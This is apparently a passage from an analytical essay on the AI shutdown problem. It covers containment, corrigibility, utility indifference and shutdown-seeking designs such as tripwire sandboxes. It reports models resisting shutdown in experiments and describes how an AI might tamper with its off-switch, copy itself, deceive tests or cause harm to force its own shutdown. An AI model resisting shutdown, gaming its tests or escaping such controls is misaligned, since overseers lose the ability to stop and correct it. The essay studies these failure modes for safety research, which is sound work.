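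Turchin therefore wants containment to keep the first kind of system from turning into the second, much as nuclear plant operators keep a chain reaction steady. To improve itself, a confined AI would need a method that it could already invent and that its operators couldn't see. Few methods are likely to meet both conditions, and operators can make self-improvement harder still by watching for jumps in computing use. He guesses that an AI about as capable as ten people working together could be both useful and safe, and that one equal to more than 1,000 people could break most of his defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet.

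Turchin's own list of weaknesses contains the best replies. His design suits a single program on one computer and won't work for a swarm. About 1,200 agents found the message board in the OpenAI incident, so any safe level would have to apply to everything that can communicate, not to each agent separately. A full containment system might also require hundreds or thousands of people to work for years and cost billions of dollars, which a developer in a race is unlikely to spend. If somebody did build it, its owners might feel safe enough to run more dangerous experiments.

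### The view that AI won't resist, or can't do without people

Some sceptics doubt that AI systems need much containment, because they think these systems have no drive to survive and will stop when people tell them to. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence support this view, and he also finds the experimental evidence weak. He examines Palisade Research's shutdown experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

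Thorstad notes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, on a single harmless task. He is right that we can learn little from this about what a model would do when a catastrophe was close. However, a shutdown guarantee has to cover whichever model an organisation runs, and that might be Grok 4. The sceptical argument is also a claim about motives. If AI systems will stop because they don't mind stopping, then people are relying on a limited kind of alignment that they hope to get without working for it.

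The other version of the argument is that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which people can always withdraw. Paul Wood, writing about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Spectator, argues that if an AI had to trick, bribe or frighten people, this would show that it was vulnerable, because they could still turn it off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could copy itself widely, or create a threat that only it could remove.

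An AI's dependence on people in general is also limited protection, because it needs help from only some people, and they may not be the ones who want it stopped. A company that profits from it or a government that hopes to use it against a rival could keep it supplied. People also come to depend on AI, and a hospital that can't work without a system can't easily threaten to shut it down. For now, AI's dependence on people is real and useful, especially for the largest models, but it will weaken as machines take over more of the work of running data centres.

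### From a failed off-switch to shared values

People sometimes go straight from "we couldn't switch it off" to "it must share all our values". Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. A sufficiently capable system could defeat every external means of stopping it.
2. Somebody will build such a system.
3. A system that people can't stop is safe only if it has the full set of human values.
4. So developers must achieve full value alignment.

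The second and third premises usually go unstated, and people can reject either of them.

Another option is not to build the system. *Can't we just unplug it?* calls avoiding systems that people can't unplug the most reliable mitigation. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* draws on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and claims that neither control nor alignment has a solution. If that is true, the failure of an off-switch isn't an argument for alignment, because alignment would fail too.

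Getting everyone to refrain from the most advanced AI development would be difficult. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will to do this doesn't exist yet. He wants governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt such development, so they have the option later. This would be an external off-switch for developers, and it has to work before the dangerous system exists.

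The third premise fails if something less than full alignment would be enough. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would have read their biographies and could work out what they would have thought. Davis offers this only as a standard that would keep an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a complete morality. One reader replied that the AI could rewrite the biographies. Others thought a powerful AI would raise moral questions the dead had never considered.

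Corrigibility is narrower still. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to tend to repair safety measures or at least report when they break, and to preserve people's ability to correct it and any new agents it makes. An agent could meet all four requirements and still have a poor grasp of what people value, but it would let them correct it or switch it off.

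*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) doubts that making a superintelligent system corrigible is any easier than giving it the right values. A corrigible system accepts limits that it could overcome, and if it does so because it values accepting them, developers still have to give it the right values. Corrigibility would have to come from the system's motives, but it requires instilling one disposition rather than a whole morality, which may be easier to do and to test. The paper also leaves open the possibility that a capable agent would reason its way to corrigibility because it needs people's trust, but such an agent might stop being corrigible once it no longer needed that trust.

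Another proposal gives the AI the goal of serving people while leaving it unsure what they want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a result known as the off-switch game, in which such an agent accepts shutdown because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. Soares and colleagues had already described how this kind of uncertainty can fail. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It would want to find out, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

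### Indifference to the switch

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it only has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonator, so that it has no reason to seize any of them.

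Soares and colleagues show how delicate the balance is between rewarding work and rewarding shutdown. Their agent earns points for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. In an invented case, the work is worth 100 points and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort of doing either reduces the value of its work to 95 points.

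| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents a press | Causes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 75 | **90.5** | 54.5 |
| 100 points | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 points | 125 | 100.5 | **144.5** |

The figures are the points the agent can expect, with its best option in bold. The agent protects itself from shutdown if the reward is too low and tries to get itself shut down if the reward is too high. In this example, it leaves the button alone for any reward between about 89 and 101 points. This range narrows as tampering gets easier, and if tampering took no effort, only a reward of exactly 100 would work.

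If the agent finds a way to make its work worth 120 points and the reward for a press stays at 100, it does better by preventing the press (113.5 points against 110). The reward therefore has to be adjusted to match what the agent expects to gain by continuing, and Armstrong developed a method for doing this.

An agent that is perfectly indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to look after the button, and might dismantle it for parts. It also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it won't prepare for an orderly shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds a requirement that the AI want to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues also required that any agents the AI creates obey shutdown commands, and they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

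Thornley's theorems show how hard it is to make an agent both useful and neutral about its shutdown button. He would give the agent no preference between shorter and longer lives, instead of trying to make it value them exactly equally. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a way this could go wrong. Suppose people would press the button in 50 of 100 possible situations. The agent causes a press in ten situations where its work is going badly and prevents a press in ten where its work is going well. There are still 50 presses, so shutdown is no more or less likely, but the agent has improved its results by taking the choice away from people.

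Thornley replies in a comment on the post that the agent gives something up by tampering, and that developers can train it to compare results only between lives of the same length. Suppose it can earn 1 point today and 2 tomorrow, or spend today blocking the shutdown button and earn 0 today and 2 tomorrow. Not blocking earns more whether its life ends today (1 point against 0) or tomorrow (3 against 2). Blocking makes the longer life more likely, but the agent gives that no weight, so it leaves the button alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such an agent may perform less well, and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

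These methods would all act on the system's motives, so none of them can replace an external off-switch. They are relevant because each aims at much less than full value alignment, yet if one worked, a failed barrier would not necessarily lead to disaster.

### Systems that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose combining a narrow motive with a barrier. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and its environment keeps it from reaching that goal until it develops a dangerous ability. For instance, developers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open on its own only by cracking the codes, and offer it access in return for useful work. The AI has to do the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

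This reverses the usual role of a tripwire, since the system is trying to set it off. Goldstein and Robinson also think the goal is relatively easy to specify. Developers can reward an AI in training each time it presses a button, but the exact balance that indifference requires would be much harder to instil. And an AI that has shut down can't keep working to make sure it succeeded, whereas one that wants to make a thousand paperclips might count them forever, or make a million more in case it had miscounted.

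Conitzer gives the AI a second goal of being helpful if it can't shut itself down. He places it inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can use it to get through, and a simple, fast off-switch sits just outside. If developers fear that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a page that shuts it down the first time it visits. If they fear that it will manipulate people, they can let it shut itself down by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than manipulating a real person.

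Both designs still depend heavily on what the AI wants. Training could produce an AI that cares about pressing the button and not about stopping, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against a permanent one. An AI that regarded every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy all the copies. Conitzer worries that a system trained to complete every objective it receives would put off the shutdown until it had finished its second task, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help much against an AI that behaves well in tests in order to be released, or one whose desires change. They also expect that an AI built to their design might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it may not be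 corrigible.

If the motive turns out wrong, Conitzer's outer sandbox remains, with the same limits as any ordinary container. This is an advantage over relying on motives alone. But in that case the shutdown goal adds nothing to the external guarantee and may introduce a new danger.

### Causing trouble in order to be stopped

An AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach the switch has a reason to make somebody else press it. Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm, because people would normally respond by shutting it down.

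Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can make misbehaviour a poor route to shutdown. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the AI's computing power until it can barely run and can't do anything to speed up the process. If good work leads to a quick shutdown and misbehaviour to a slow one, the AI should choose good work. They also see misbehaving to get shut down as a safe way to fail. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its developers can stop it and adjust its environment.

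The reply works well when the trouble is disturbing pictures, but much less well when the agent has access to a power grid. The operators would have to cut its computing power without shutting it down, just when they most want it gone, and the AI may correctly predict that they will choose the fastest way to stop it. Causing trouble also doesn't require the exceptional ability that would open Conitzer's inner sandbox, since an ordinary agent with a payment account can do plenty of damage. Strict limits on permissions would therefore matter more for an AI that wants to be stopped than for one that doesn't.

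The opposite danger is that the AI works well for years and people come to depend on it completely before it reaches the switch. If a published discovery enabled it to do so, going back to an older model might not help, because the older model could use the discovery too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never.

A shutdown-seeking AI might also perform worse, since it may waste effort trying to get shut down. Thorstad argues that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem generally carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding this loss by using shutdown-seeking systems only during development and then releasing systems with other goals, but the released systems would not have the tripwire.

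### Why the developer must not build a stronger one

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for his design to keep people from ever creating a dangerous AI. For every dangerous combination of abilities:

- some lower level of those abilities must be enough to get through the inner sandbox;
- developers must try out a system between the two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they try a more powerful one;
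- that system must immediately break out and press the button;
- developers must then stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose that, on a simple scale of capability, a system can get through the inner sandbox at 60 and becomes dangerous at 80. A developer whose models reach 50 and then 70 gets a warning, because the second model shuts itself down. If the models go from 50 straight to 85, the developer gets no warning. A real system has many abilities and might reach 85 at persuasion while still at 40 for hacking, so each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the sandbox.

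The fourth assumption is about the developer and may be the hardest to satisfy. A model that has just switched itself off is the company's most capable model, and it was about to be useful. The company could raise the inner barrier from 60 to 75 and run the model again, which would cut the margin before danger from 20 points to 5. Conitzer thinks a restart might make sense after a proper investigation, but he fears a race in which companies take increasing risks. If the barrier reached 90, a model at 85 would be dangerous but unable to reach the button, so it would have to keep working.
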